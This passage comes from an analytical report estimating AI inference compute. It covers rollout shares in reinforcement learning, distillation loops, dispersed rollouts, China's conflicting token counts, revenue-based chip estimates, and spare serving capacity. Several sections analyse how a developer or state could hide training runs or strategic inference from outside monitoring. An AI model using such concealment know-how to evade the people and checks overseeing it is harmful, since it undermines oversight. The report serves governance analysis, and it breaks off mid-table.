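The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives some of the most detailed recent figures, for an open model with 501 billion weights from the AI laboratory Reflection. Pre-training used 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for 21.9 days. The main reinforcement learning run used about 10,500 for about four weeks and generated more than 100 million rollouts. In that run, 3.9 to 5.4 chips ran inference for every chip that did the training, so inference took 80–84% of the chips. Inference therefore used roughly 240,000 chip-days, compared with 135,000 for all of pre-training. Across the two stages, more than half of the chip time went to inference.

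Rollouts' share of the arithmetic is much smaller than their share of chip time. Pre-training on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. If we assume that the average rollout had 100,000 tokens, the rollouts took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a seventh as much. The shares differ because chips wait for memory during decode, and some also wait for the longest rollouts to finish. In Gao and colleagues' measurements, three-quarters of the rollouts finished in the first 30% of the rollout phase. Chip time is the more useful measure for an outside observer because it determines how many buildings and how much power a developer needs.

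Other projects divide their chips differently. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a system with three inference servers for each training server, so 75% of its servers run inference. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports an even split of 512 chips for a model with 397 billion weights. The largest model in *Thomson* (2026) used 80 chips for rollouts and 128 for training, and the main experiments in *SCALECUA* (2026) gave rollouts only 25%. The last three show that an 80% share isn't a general rule, even in 2026.

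Some developers make all the chips wait for the rollouts to finish before training begins, so researchers instead measure the share of time that rollouts take. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that rollouts took 71% of the time on one task, training 22% and scoring 7%. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites earlier measurements of about 70%, about 85% and, for tasks with long outputs, more than 90%.

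The share of training compute that goes to inference is unknown for the largest commercial developers. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Over roughly the following year, the figure was 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, both Chinese developers. The rest paid for experiments, unreleased models, synthetic data and other research, and companies rarely disclose how they divide it. Even if the exact share of a final run used for rollouts were known, the inference share of most research spending would still be unknown.

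### Training a successor on expensive answers

Synthetic data is text that one model generates for training another. A developer can use a lot of inference compute to generate proofs or computer programs, then discard the wrong ones and add the rest to the next model's training data.

Forethought describes a repeated version of this, called iterated distillation and amplification. The developer uses extra inference compute to improve a model's answers (amplification), then trains a successor to give those better answers without the extra compute (distillation). The developer then repeats both steps with the successor.

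Take again a model with 100 billion active parameters, and suppose it has a 20% chance of solving each of a million problems, using 1,000 tokens per attempt. One cycle could work like this:

1. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem. This takes 16 billion tokens, or 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP.
2. A checker finds at least one right answer for 97% of the problems, and the developer keeps one for each.
3. The developer trains a successor once on these 970,000 answers, which takes about 5.8 × 10^20 FLOP.

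Inference accounts for 85% of the arithmetic in this cycle. Suppose the successor solves 50% of such problems at the first attempt, since it won't reach 97%. That gain is modest, because the original model could do about as well with three attempts and a checker. The gain can be larger on harder problems in the next cycle. If the original solves 1% of these per attempt and the successor 5%, 16 attempts produce a right answer for 15% of the problems with the original and 56% with the successor. The developer then has right answers to nearly four times as many problems to train on.

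The success rates here are invented, but the method has worked in the game of Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) used a neural network to guide a search through possible moves, calling it thousands of times. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search preferred, and repeated the process. After 40 days and 29 million games against itself, the program had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185 with search. Without search, its rating was 3,055, roughly that of a human professional. Distillation thus produced a strong player that needed very little inference, although search still added more than 2,000 points.

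A game of Go also has a clear winner, which many language tasks lack. Forethought warns that the process might soon stop improving language models, might need ever larger ones, or might take years of engineering. If it did work, a company could greatly improve its best model without anyone outside knowing until it was released.

Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs of such a loop in public data. He compared models with the "Chinchilla-optimal" size, which a 2022 study found would make the best use of a given amount of training compute. The ratio of actual to optimal size has fallen to about 0.58 times its previous value each year, and developers train the models on more tokens to compensate. Smaller models are cheaper to run, and the cost of reaching a given test score is also falling quickly, so developers can generate training data more cheaply. But he cautions that he can't observe the loop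 directly in his data. A company that only wanted to serve customers cheaply would also build smaller models, so these trends are weak evidence that anyone is running the loop.

Synthetic data generation can be hard to separate from customer traffic. For example, Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's model, to help train its own. If the claim is correct, some of the inference used to train a Chinese model was part of an American company's serving load.

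### Rollouts far from the trainer

Like other parallel attempts, rollouts can run at several sites, provided each site gets the new weights soon enough. The table shows four examples.

| Source | Weights in the model | Where the rollouts ran | Transfer of new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaghouar and colleagues | 32 billion | Volunteers' computers around the world | 62 GB, in 14 minutes on average |
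| Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AuroraRL* | 4–14 billion | Up to four regions on three continents | About 0.2 GB for the model with 8 billion weights |
| Gao and colleagues | 8 and 32 billion | Dedicated chips and chips shared with a serving workload | Under 20 seconds at 20 gigabits a second |
| Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* | 1.04 trillion | Three or four clusters around the world | About 98% smaller than the full weights |

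Jaghouar and colleagues sent the complete weights at about 590 megabits a second, a speed that some home connections reach. Their run showed that the method was practical, but the training improved the model only slightly. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 76.6 to 78.8, and its score on an instruction-following test fell by 1.9 points. They attribute the limited improvement partly to the starting model, which had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning.

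Later systems send much less data. Ruan and colleagues found that only 1–3% of the weights change in each step, partly because many adjustments are too small to change a weight once it is rounded to a 16-bit number. Sending only the changes cut the 16-gigabyte transfer for the 8-billion-weight model 79-fold. Training was at most 9% slower than in an ideal single data centre with a very fast network. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports a reduction of more than 100-fold in a live test over the public internet.

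The example with a trillion weights is Composer 2, a programming model from the software company Cursor. Fireworks AI supplied the inference, so this is a vendor's account of its own product, although Ruan and colleagues also cite Cursor's report that the main chips were in three regions. At two bytes per weight, the full model is about 2 terabytes, which would take almost eight hours to send at Jaghouar and colleagues' speed. A 98% reduction leaves about 40 gigabytes, which would take nine to ten minutes. Ruan and colleagues say Cursor spread the work because no single region could host all of it, so a developer may have good reasons to spread out rollouts even if it has nothing to hide.

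Beam is a weaker example. Its sandboxes, the isolated computers where agents run their code, were in more than 20 clusters across four regions, but the report doesn't describe the rollout chips as dispersed.

Rollouts can also run on the same equipment that serves customers. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a rollout pool of standard servers running vLLM, an open program for serving language models. Fireworks AI says it reuses its production inference system for rollouts. Gao and colleagues ran rollouts on chips that were also handling a serving workload. The rollouts gave way whenever requests surged, and serving still met its speed targets. The experiments used at most 64 serving chips, but a company that did this at scale would not need a separate rollout site that satellites could find.

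### What might still give the training away?

Serving sites also receive new weights, but usually only when the developer updates the product. A reinforcement learning run sends new weights repeatedly from one trainer to every rollout site, perhaps for weeks. In Jaghouar and colleagues' run, each round of training took 21 or 22 minutes. An observer who could monitor the links between data centres might notice regular bursts of traffic from one site to several others, even if encryption hid the content.

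Researchers have measured the size and speed of these transfers, but whether an outsider could recognise them has to be inferred, and depends on how much other traffic there is. Suppose a rollout site with 10,000 H100-equivalents also serves customers and receives three 40-gigabyte updates an hour, or 120 gigabytes in total. At Epoch AI's throughput for short requests and about 4 bytes per token, customers would send the site about 2,800 gigabytes of text an hour, or about 180 if real throughput is 16 times lower. The updates could therefore be a small addition to the traffic or a large part of it. Companies also copy databases and backups between sites on a schedule, which could look similar.

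The other possible trace is the trainer itself, which still needs closely connected chips. Beam's trainer had about 1,600 to 2,100 of them. At about 2.6 kilowatts each, they would need only 4 to 6 megawatts, so a developer could put them in a small data centre or among the serving chips at a larger one. The power-meter test in the previous section was for a training job that dominates its site.

That test also looked for a cycle of about one second. Qwen-CUA's trainer made 1,000 updates in about five days, or one every seven minutes. The chips process many smaller batches within each update, which might produce a faster rhythm, but a detector designed for pre-training could miss it. But Beam's inference servers pause to load each new set of weights, and they process prompts in coordinated waves. Both could leave a pattern in the power use of the rollout chips. The Beam report describes the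 software but doesn't measure its effect on power, so this too is inferred.

Even a clear pattern of this kind would only distinguish reinforcement learning from serving. Cursor's run, which was meant to improve a commercial programming tool, would also produce regular weight transfers.

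## What do token volumes and revenue say about a country's inference capacity?

Token counts and revenue are public, so analysts can use them without satellite images, power measurements or network monitoring. The Chinese government publishes the number of tokens that AI models process in the country each day, and companies announce their own token counts and sales. In principle, an analyst could estimate computing capacity from either. But two Chinese government institutes gave token counts for June 2026 that differ by a factor of almost three, and the published accounts don't define what either institute counted.

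### China's official series

Most of the series comes from China's National Data Administration, a government agency. Zhang (2026), writing for the state news service ECNS, gives the agency's figures for early 2024, the end of 2025 and March 2026, and notes that no independent data were immediately available to verify them. Tang (2026), in *China's data production hits 52.26 zettabytes in 2025*, adds a figure for the start of 2025, and TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025) gives one for mid-2025.

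The origin of the 500 trillion figure for June 2026 is less certain. It appeared in late August in a report by the state broadcaster CCTV. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) says it measures the total processing by models, but doesn't name the body that collected it. In October CAICT, a government research institute, also gave about 500 trillion, according to IT之家's news report *中国信通院：6 月国内词元日均消耗量约 500 万亿，是 2025 年 12 月的近 4 倍* (2026). IT之家's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量，截至 6 月日均词元调用量超 175 万亿* (2026) reports that a week later CCID, an institute under the industry ministry, put the June figure at more than 175 trillion.

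| Date | Tokens a day | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 100 billion | National Data Administration |
| Start of 2025 | more than 1 trillion | National Data Administration |
| End of June 2025 | more than 30 trillion | National Data Administration |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | National Data Administration |
| March 2026 | more than 140 trillion | National Data Administration |
| June 2026 | about 500 trillion | CCTV, CAICT |
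| June 2026 | more than 175 trillion | CCID |

Officials had not settled on one figure by November. Global Times (2026) reports that a government-affiliated academy's annual internet review still used the March figure of 140 trillion, while CCTV repeated the 500 trillion figure in November.

Jiang (2026) calculates in *‘Token economy’ emerging as AI use soars in China, experts tell conference* that 140 trillion tokens a day is about 100,000 per person in China. On the same basis, 500 trillion is about 360,000 per person. Nobody reads or writes that much in a day, so software must be producing and consuming most of the tokens.

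### Why did the count jump?

A rise from 140 trillion to 500 trillion tokens a day in three months means growth of 53% a month, compared with 12% a month in the three months before. The series grew faster in the first half of 2025, by about 76% a month, but it started from about 1 trillion. In the spring of 2026 the country would have had to increase its daily volume by 360 trillion tokens, more than twice its entire daily volume in March.

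ByteDance's figures suggest that the June national count covers more kinds of use than the March count. In April the company disclosed that its Doubao models processed more than 120 trillion tokens a day (Yang, 2026, *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*). By June the total was 180 trillion, the president of its cloud business announced (TMTPOST, 2026, *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion*). If the national counts included all of these tokens, everyone else in China used about 20 trillion a day in March and 320 trillion in June. That would be a 16-fold increase in about three months, while ByteDance's usage grew by half.

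CCID's figure of 175 trillion tokens for the whole country is slightly less than ByteDance's figure for its Doubao models alone. Either CCID leaves out some of Doubao's tokens or ByteDance counts them differently.

Some of the growth is real, because agents use many more tokens than chatbots. TechNode reports that Tencent's Hunyuan 3 model received 68 times as many token calls in its first week as its predecessor. OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many companies' models, offers a check from outside the Chinese government. Yang puts its volume at 27 trillion tokens in the week to 5 April 2026. It was 252 trillion in the last full week of November, according to a Hong Kong news report, 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026). Volume therefore rose ninefold in under eight months, or by about a third each month. But OpenRouter's customers are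 mostly developers, and many of them work outside China.

CAICT's comparison is also evidence that the growth is real. It describes the June figure as nearly four times that of December 2025, which implies more than 125 trillion for December, while the National Data Administration reported 100 trillion for that month. If CAICT used the same method for both months, a change of definition can't explain the nearly fourfold rise, but CAICT may have taken its two figures from different counts.

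China's reported AI computing capacity rose by about 51% in the first half of 2026. CCID's figure, which is 75% above the official count for December, fits that growth much better than a fivefold increase does. But the hardware growth doesn't rule out a fivefold increase, because the same chips can process more tokens with smaller models or better software. For example, 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026), a brief report from a Chinese financial news site, says that Mooncake, a system that assigns prefill and decode to separate groups of chips, handles 75% more requests on the same hardware.

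Annual totals are also hard to interpret, because China's total for 2025 doesn't fit its daily counts. The National Data Administration counted about 21.1 quadrillion tokens that year, according to Xinhua's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026), or an average of 58 trillion a day. In the administration's daily series, use rose from about 1 trillion to about 30 trillion in the first half of the year. If the increase was steady, use averaged about 15 trillion a day in those months and must have averaged about 100 trillion in the second half. But the daily series reached that level only at the end of December. The annual total comes from a survey, which may include private systems that the daily count misses.

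In September, China Telecom's research institute forecast a total of 100 quadrillion tokens for 2026, as 每经网's *我国词元需求呈现爆发式增长 预计2026年消耗量将达到10亿亿* (2026) reports. If daily use had stayed at 500 trillion from June onwards, the year's total would be about 130 quadrillion. If daily use was only 175 trillion in June, it would have to average about 400 trillion in the second half to reach the forecast. The forecast thus agrees with neither count. It also misstates its own growth rate as nearly 12 times a year, when the roughly 350-fold rise in annual use it projects by 2030 works out to about 4.3 times a year.

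The June figure most likely reflects both rapid growth and a wider definition. Nobody has published enough detail to show how much each contributed.

### What the companies count

Yang and 虎嗅网's *Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, compiles figures that American companies disclosed. Many of these cover only the API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model. The table converts the figures to daily rates and adds ByteDance's.

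| Company | Period | Tokens a day | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | First half of 2025 | 2.8 trillion | Not stated |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 8.6 trillion | API |
| Google | Last quarter of 2025 | 14 trillion | API |
| OpenAI | April 2026 | 22 trillion | API |
| Google | I/O conference, 2026 | 27 trillion | API |
| Google | I/O conference, 2026 | 107 trillion | All products |
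| Google | Second quarter of 2026 | 32 trillion | API |
| ByteDance | April 2026 | more than 120 trillion | Not stated |
| ByteDance | June 2026 | 180 trillion | Not stated |

Microsoft's figure may be too high. Yang traces it to the company's July 2025 results call, and Microsoft's financial year ends in June. If the 500 trillion tokens covered the full year, the daily average was only 1.4 trillion.

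At the same event, Google gave two token volumes, one almost four times as large as the other. The larger one includes its own products, such as search and its chatbot. ByteDance's 180 trillion tokens a day is almost seven times the volume of Google's API, but 1.7 times the volume of all Google's products. 虎嗅网 considers the second comparison fairer if ByteDance also counts its own products, which seems likely. Doubao had 382 million monthly users, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026), so ByteDance's volume is about 470,000 tokens a day per user. Ordinary chat can't account for that. Yang attributes much of the volume to video generation, where a single clip can take tens of millions of tokens.

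China's total is also much smaller on a narrower count. CAICT estimated that enterprises used 2 quadrillion tokens on public clouds in 2025, according to *全国首个Token服务性能监测平台发布* (2026) in the state newspaper 经济参考报. This is less than a tenth of the 21.1 quadrillion that the National Data Administration counted for that year. CAICT forecast about another 2 quadrillion for the first quarter of 2026 alone, or 22 trillion a day. On that forecast, China's enterprise use of public clouds early in the year was about the same as OpenAI's API traffic in April.

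### Why equal counts can mean unequal work

Two token counts with the same coverage can still represent very different amounts of computation. A chip spends longer on each token it generates (decode) than on each token it reads (prefill), so a service that summarises long documents needs fewer chips per token than one that writes long chains of reasoning. Most published totals combine input and output tokens.

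Agents make the problem worse because they send the same text to the model repeatedly. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, calls the model 50 times, and adds 2,000 tokens to its history after each call. If it sends the whole history every time, it sends 3.45 million input tokens, of which only 118,000 are new. A provider that stores its earlier results in the KV cache can skip most of the arithmetic for the repeated tokens. It could truthfully report either number, although the first is 29 times the second. If agents caused much of the jump in June, China's token count could therefore have risen several times faster than the computation behind it.

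The compute needed per token also depends on model size. A model with 100 billion active parameters does ten times as much arithmetic per token as one with 10 billion, but a token from either adds one to the count. Video is even harder to convert into compute, because video generators commonly refine a clip in many passes. The usual estimate of 2 FLOP per parameter could greatly understate the work for each token.

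Tokens also aren't necessarily generated in the country that developed the model. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, tested its GLM-5.3-Flash model on OpenRouter and another platform in August, and said that all the requests ran on clusters of Chinese-made chips. Customers abroad were presumably using hardware in China. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, was meanwhile seeking to sell them through Amazon's cloud and share the revenue, which would put Chinese models on foreign hardware.

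### From tokens to computing capacity

Despite these problems, a rough conversion shows which claims are physically possible:

capacity = tokens per day × 2 × active parameters ÷ (86,400 × utilisation)

The 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day, and utilisation is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that the operator actually achieves. With 500 trillion tokens, 30 billion active parameters and 30% utilisation:

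500 × 10^12 × 2 × 30 × 10^9 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP a day

Dividing by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives 347 EFLOP/s of useful work, and dividing that by 0.3 gives 1,160 EFLOP/s of capacity. The table shows the same calculation for other model sizes and for CCID's count. It compares the results with the industry ministry's figure for China's AI computing capacity, which was 2,185 EFLOP/s at the end of June 2026.

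| Active parameters | Capacity for 175 trillion a day | Share of 2,185 EFLOP/s | Capacity for 500 trillion a day | Share of 2,185 EFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 135 EFLOP/s | 6% | 390 EFLOP/s | 18% |
| 30 billion | 405 EFLOP/s | 19% | 1,160 EFLOP/s | 53% |
| 100 billion | 1,350 EFLOP/s | 62% | 3,860 EFLOP/s | 177% |

The lowest and highest results differ by a factor of 29. The rows for smaller models are probably closer to the truth. In OpenRouter's November ranking, the four most used models all had "Flash" in their names, a label developers usually give to their smaller and cheaper models. Together they processed 60% of the platform's tokens. OpenRouter's data isn't a sample of Chinese use, but customers in China also care about price.

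Utilisation adds more uncertainty. With 8-bit numbers and short prompts, the throughput that Epoch AI modelled for Blackwell chips corresponds to about 70% of their peak speed. The estimate based on Kimi's prices is 16 times lower, or about 4.4% of peak. Over that range, the 1,160 EFLOP/s estimated for 500 trillion tokens could be anything from about 500 to 7,900. If nine-tenths of the tokens came from the cache and needed almost no arithmetic, the estimate would fall from 1,160 to about 120.

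### What does 2,185 EFLOP/s measure?

The ministry's figure is 177% higher than a year earlier, according to *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026), a report in Xinhua's Korean edition. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that the director of another official body, the National Institute of Data Development, gave 2,400 EFLOP/s for the same date. He also gave the figure of 51% growth since the end of 2025. The two official figures differ by only 10%, which is reassuring, although both may rely on the same data.

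Neither report gives the number format, which changes the number of chips the figure implies by a factor of two or more. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers. China's reported capacity would equal about 2.2 million H100s if the ministry counts 16-bit operations, but 1.1 million if it counts 8-bit ones. The independent estimates of China's chips in an earlier section were about 2.8 million H100-equivalents and, from IFP, about 3.6 million excluding foreign clouds. Both are closer to the 16-bit figure, but this is weak support because the estimates are very uncertain.

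The number format also affects the comparison with tokens. If the ministry counts 16-bit operations but operators run their models with 8-bit numbers, the same chips could provide up to about 4,400 EFLOP/s. They could then process even 500 trillion tokens a day on models with 100 billion active parameters, though this would leave little capacity for training.

It is also unclear whether the 2,185 EFLOP/s includes chips in storage or in company research centres. It presumably excludes capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, although some of the tokens in the national count may be generated there. Xinhua also reports that the country's computing facilities are 71.4% utilised, but doesn't explain whether this is the share of racks that are occupied or the share of time that machines are working. Either way, it differs from the 30% in the conversion, which is the share of their peak arithmetic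 speed that chips achieve.

With these reservations, the two official figures together put an upper limit on the average size of the models in use. If all 2,185 EFLOP/s went to inference at 30% utilisation, China could process 500 trillion tokens a day with models averaging at most about 57 billion active parameters. Training and research need some of the chips, so the real average would have to be smaller, unless operators used a faster number format or many of the tokens came from a cache. This calculation requires knowing the capacity already, so it can't be used to estimate capacity from the token count.

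### How much inference does revenue pay for?

Revenue avoids some of the counting problems, because a dollar is the same unit at every company. Companies usually quote a run rate, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. 虎嗅网 gives run rates for the end of July 2026 of more than $40 billion for OpenAI and about $65 billion for Anthropic. Reuters attributed the Anthropic figure to an unnamed source. 虎嗅网 also gives about $4 billion for ByteDance's AI models, citing the news outlet Caixin, and about $1 billion for Zhipu. None of these figures are audited.

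An analyst can convert revenue into tokens by dividing by the price. Anthropic's revenue of $65 billion a year is $178 million a day. Epoch AI calculated that 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, plus the 125 million input tokens read to produce them, cost $300, an average of about $2.30 per million tokens. At that price, Anthropic's revenue would pay for 77 trillion tokens a day, somewhat less than Google's total for all its products. If customers mostly bought cheaper models at a tenth of that price, the same revenue would pay for 770 trillion, more than the highest count for all of China.

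The number of chips can be estimated without counting tokens:

H100-equivalents = revenue × (1 − gross margin) ÷ yearly cost of one H100-equivalent

At $2 an hour, an H100-equivalent costs about $17,500 a year. With Epoch AI's guess of a 50% gross margin, OpenAI's revenue would support 1.1 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic's 1.9 million. These figures are of the same order of magnitude as Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, which were based on other evidence: 1.7 million for OpenAI's whole fleet and at least 1 million for Anthropic's. The check is partly circular for OpenAI, because the $2 hourly price came from its cloud spending and estimated fleet size.

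Anthropic's revenue pays for 1.1 million H100-equivalents if its margin is 70%, and for 2.6 million if it is 30%. Subscriptions complicate the estimate further, because a company earns the same monthly fee from a customer who hardly uses the product as from one who reaches the usage limit every day.

Revenue can also change without any change in inference. CAICT found that the average price of model services in China was 13.46 yuan in 2026, almost twice that of the second half of 2025. An analyst who assumed constant prices would have mistaken the resulting rise in revenue for a near doubling of use. In other cases, revenue grows more slowly than use. MiniMax reported that its token consumption in July was 20 times that of January, but its run rate rose only about fivefold, from about $150 million in February to more than $800 million in August. An estimate based on revenue alone would have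 greatly understated the growth in tokens.

### More tokens in China, more money in America

虎嗅网 presents it as a puzzle that China appears to process more tokens than the United States even though it has fewer chips. Revenue is also puzzling, because ByteDance reports more tokens than the American developers' published API figures combined but earns less than a tenth of what Anthropic does.

Part of the puzzle arises because the revenue and token figures cover different products. OpenAI's revenue includes ChatGPT subscriptions, but its 22 trillion tokens a day include only the API, so dividing one by the other gives about $5 per million tokens, which is too high. No American agency publishes a national token total, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given a figure for all its products, as Google has, so nobody can say with confidence that China processes more tokens than the United States.

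Price explains much of the rest. ByteDance's $4 billion a year, spread over 180 trillion tokens a day, comes to about 6 cents per million tokens. The average for Claude Opus 4.7 is about 38 times as high. CAICT's average price for typical foreign models released in 2026 was about 117.8 yuan, nearly nine times the Chinese average. If the same ratio holds for these two companies, a roughly fourfold gap remains. Tokens that nobody pays for directly, such as those for Doubao's free users and ByteDance's own apps, could account for it.

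Some of the difference in price probably reflects larger models, which need more hardware per token, and some is profit. Faster answers also need more hardware, because each chip produces fewer tokens. In August, CAICT measured average output speeds of 113 tokens a second for typical foreign models and 78 for Chinese ones. A large token count in China is therefore compatible with a large amount of hardware in America.

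Estimates from revenue lead to the same conclusion. OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales would together support about 3 million H100-equivalents, more than China's entire reported capacity, whichever number format that figure uses. The same formula gives only 114,000 for ByteDance, while its token count implies 210,000 to 420,000, assuming 30 billion active parameters and 30% utilisation. Revenue is likely to underestimate capacity where much of the use is free, so relying on it would make China's capacity look smaller than it is.

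### What neither gauge covers

A developer's own research brings in no revenue and may not appear in its published token counts. At the speed assumed earlier, Anthropic's 30,000 research agents would write about 130 billion tokens a day. If they read 25 tokens for each one they write, the total would be about 3.4 trillion a day, more than Microsoft's reported daily average for the first half of 2025.

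Token volumes and revenue can also miss inference on private hardware. Yang describes Chinese insurers, manufacturers and government systems that run AI models on their own equipment and don't appear in public rankings of token use. They can do this because many Chinese developers let anyone download their models. Xinhua reports more than 10 billion downloads worldwide, but download counts don't show how much inference people later ran. An intelligence agency running an open model on its own chips would have no customers to bill and no reason to report its token use.

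Because of these gaps, token volumes and revenue can at best give a lower limit on a country's capacity. For China, reasonable assumptions can put that limit at 135 EFLOP/s or at 1,160, and it would be much lower if most of the tokens were cached. The official capacity figure is uncertain by only about a factor of two, because of the number format, so an analyst who even partly trusts it learns little about total capacity from the token count. Revenue works better for companies whose customers pay for most of what they use. It might give Anthropic's serving capacity to within a factor of two or three, but it can't be applied to a country with many free services.

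A strategic use would be hard to detect even if it were counted, for example because an agency bought its inference from a commercial cloud through a front company. Research agents on Anthropic's scale would add 0.7% to a national total of 500 trillion tokens. The difference between CAICT's and CCID's figures for June is about 95 times that addition. An agency that summarised 100 million intercepted documents a day would use about 0.9 trillion tokens a day. One new site in Beijing can already process more than that, and Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Token Factory Reaches Daily Capacity of 1.4 Trillion Tokens* (2026) gives the site's long-term goal as 10 trillion a day.

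Only the largest uses would noticeably raise a national token total. A million agents running day and night, with the same balance of reading and writing, would use about 112 trillion tokens a day, nearly three times the growth in China's official count in the first quarter of 2026. But the total would not show whether those agents were working for paying customers. Observers could easily attribute a rise of that size to commercial demand, as the industry did with a larger one in August.

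## Could existing capacity be switched to a strategic use unnoticed?

A state can switch to a strategic use by having an operator give different work to some of the chips it already runs, which requires no construction that satellites could detect. Whether outsiders notice depends on how many chips the operator can reassign without disrupting service to customers, and on how well outsiders know what the remaining chips are doing.

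### Why serving fleets have slack

Requests arrive unevenly and customers expect quick answers, so operators keep enough chips for the busiest moments. *MOLT* (2026), a paper on sharing chips between jobs, compares peak and average load over a week in three records of real requests. The peak was 1.7 times the average for a chat service on Microsoft's Azure cloud, 3.0 times for an Azure coding service and 4.1 times in a record called BurstGPT. With just enough chips for the peak, average use would be 59%, 33% and 24% of capacity.

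Operators can reduce this waste by autoscaling, which means adding and removing chips as the load changes. But a new copy of a model takes minutes to start, which is too slow for sudden bursts. In a Microsoft record that Gao and colleagues examined, the busiest second in one five-minute window had 4.2 times as many requests as the average second. Operators therefore also leave a margin. One platform's default target is to keep its chips only 60% busy.

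Rarely used models waste even more capacity. *C2CServe* (2026) describes three weeks of requests for 89 models at Alibaba, in which the median active model was idle for 96% of the hours. Different models are often busy at different times, so the fleet as a whole is much less idle.

*ModelLess* (2026) tested how much chip time an operator could recover from such services. In a replay of a week's requests, the system released a model's chips after one minute without a request and returned them when the next request came. This freed 47.8% of the chip time. The median gap was 62 seconds, but 59% of the freed time was in gaps of more than an hour. Research agents could probably work in those longer gaps, but an attack on a live network could not stop whenever a customer came back.

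Spare capacity can also last for months. On the platform studied in *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), daily requests peaked in the late summer and autumn of 2025, then declined into early 2026. An operator that had bought enough chips for the peak would have had spare ones afterwards.

### What utilisation figures measure

The 71.4% reported for China's computing facilities looks like a measure of slack, but it isn't one. The Korean edition of Xinhua calls it an operating rate. The agency's Chinese report, by Zhou and Tang (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*, uses the term 上架率, or "racking rate", which normally means the share of racks that hold equipment. The other 28.6% would then be empty racks, which have no chips to reassign. The figure also covers computing facilities of all kinds, and says nothing about how busy the installed machines are. (Zhou and Tang also specify that the 2,185 EFLOP/s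 reported for China's AI computing capacity counts 16-bit operations.)

UDN's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* (2026) reports CAICT's finding that the racking rate, the share of racks with servers installed, exceeds 75% in only seven Chinese provinces. An analyst who mistook this rate for utilisation would look for spare chips in the provinces with the lowest rates, but a low rate indicates empty racks rather than idle chips.

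Records of the jobs on a fleet are more informative. Alibaba has published 185 days of these records for a fleet that grew to 155,410 chips. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) reports 255 million chip-hours of demand and 588 million of supply, which suggests that jobs occupied only 43% of the fleet. Using the same data, Li (2026) found in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* that jobs occupied nearly all of the fleet.

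Missing records probably explain most of the difference. Li found that the job records were very incomplete until about day 108. Jobs recorded in the last 75 days used 252 million chip-hours, almost as much as the other study's total for all 185 days. Even if all 155,410 chips had been available throughout those days, jobs would have occupied them 90% of the time.

An occupied chip can still have spare capacity. When Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real requests on eight Nvidia H800 chips, the arithmetic units were busy only 18.9% of the time on average. The test was small and used one small model. Operators also can't use all of the remaining 81%, because extra work competes for memory and can delay customers' answers.

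### How much could an operator take?

The best evidence comes from *Valve* (2026), which describes production clusters with 8,045 chips that run batch inference whenever customers' requests leave room. Over a week, the chips spent an average of 34.6% of their time on batch work. That work would otherwise have needed 2,170 dedicated chips, so the operator gained the equivalent of 27% of the fleet without adding any chips.

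The same share of a fleet of 1 million H100-equivalents would provide 270,000. That is enough for the research agents, the search for software flaws and the reading of intercepted text, even on the higher estimates given earlier, but not for continuous video analysis with a large model. One operator's clusters may not be typical, but most of these uses would still fit if the true share were only 4%.

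An operator that has already filled its idle capacity with batch work can postpone some of that work instead. Li attributes 20% of the power used by jobs on Alibaba's fleet to low-priority work, which the operator can interrupt. The amount varies from hour to hour. An operator that needed capacity for 24 hours without a break could, 95% of the time, count on only about 55% of the average amount.

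Li found that high-priority jobs that had already waited at least an hour amounted to an average of 0.008 megawatts, in a fleet that needed about 56 megawatts. An operator in a hurry could therefore gain almost no capacity from the queue and would have to stop low-priority jobs that were already running. The owners of those jobs might notice, but they presumably accepted the risk of interruption when they chose low priority.

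A power meter would show little change, because one busy job would replace another. The fleet's power use also varied little over the day, with an average swing of about 6% between the highest and lowest hours, so a steady load would be less suspicious than the rhythm of customer requests suggests. Ordinary growth raised power use by 39% between the first and last weeks. Li calculated these power figures from job records because Alibaba published no meter readings.

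The Chinese government can already assign some of the country's computing capacity. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) describes a national platform that monitors 1,129 facilities and can schedule 110 EFLOP/s for the economy, scientific research and government services. That equals about 110,000 H100s if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic. The capacity may not be idle, but a government job on the platform would not be unusual.

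### Minutes to reassign, years to build

Reassigning a chip takes far less time than building a site for it.

| Change | Approximate time | Source |
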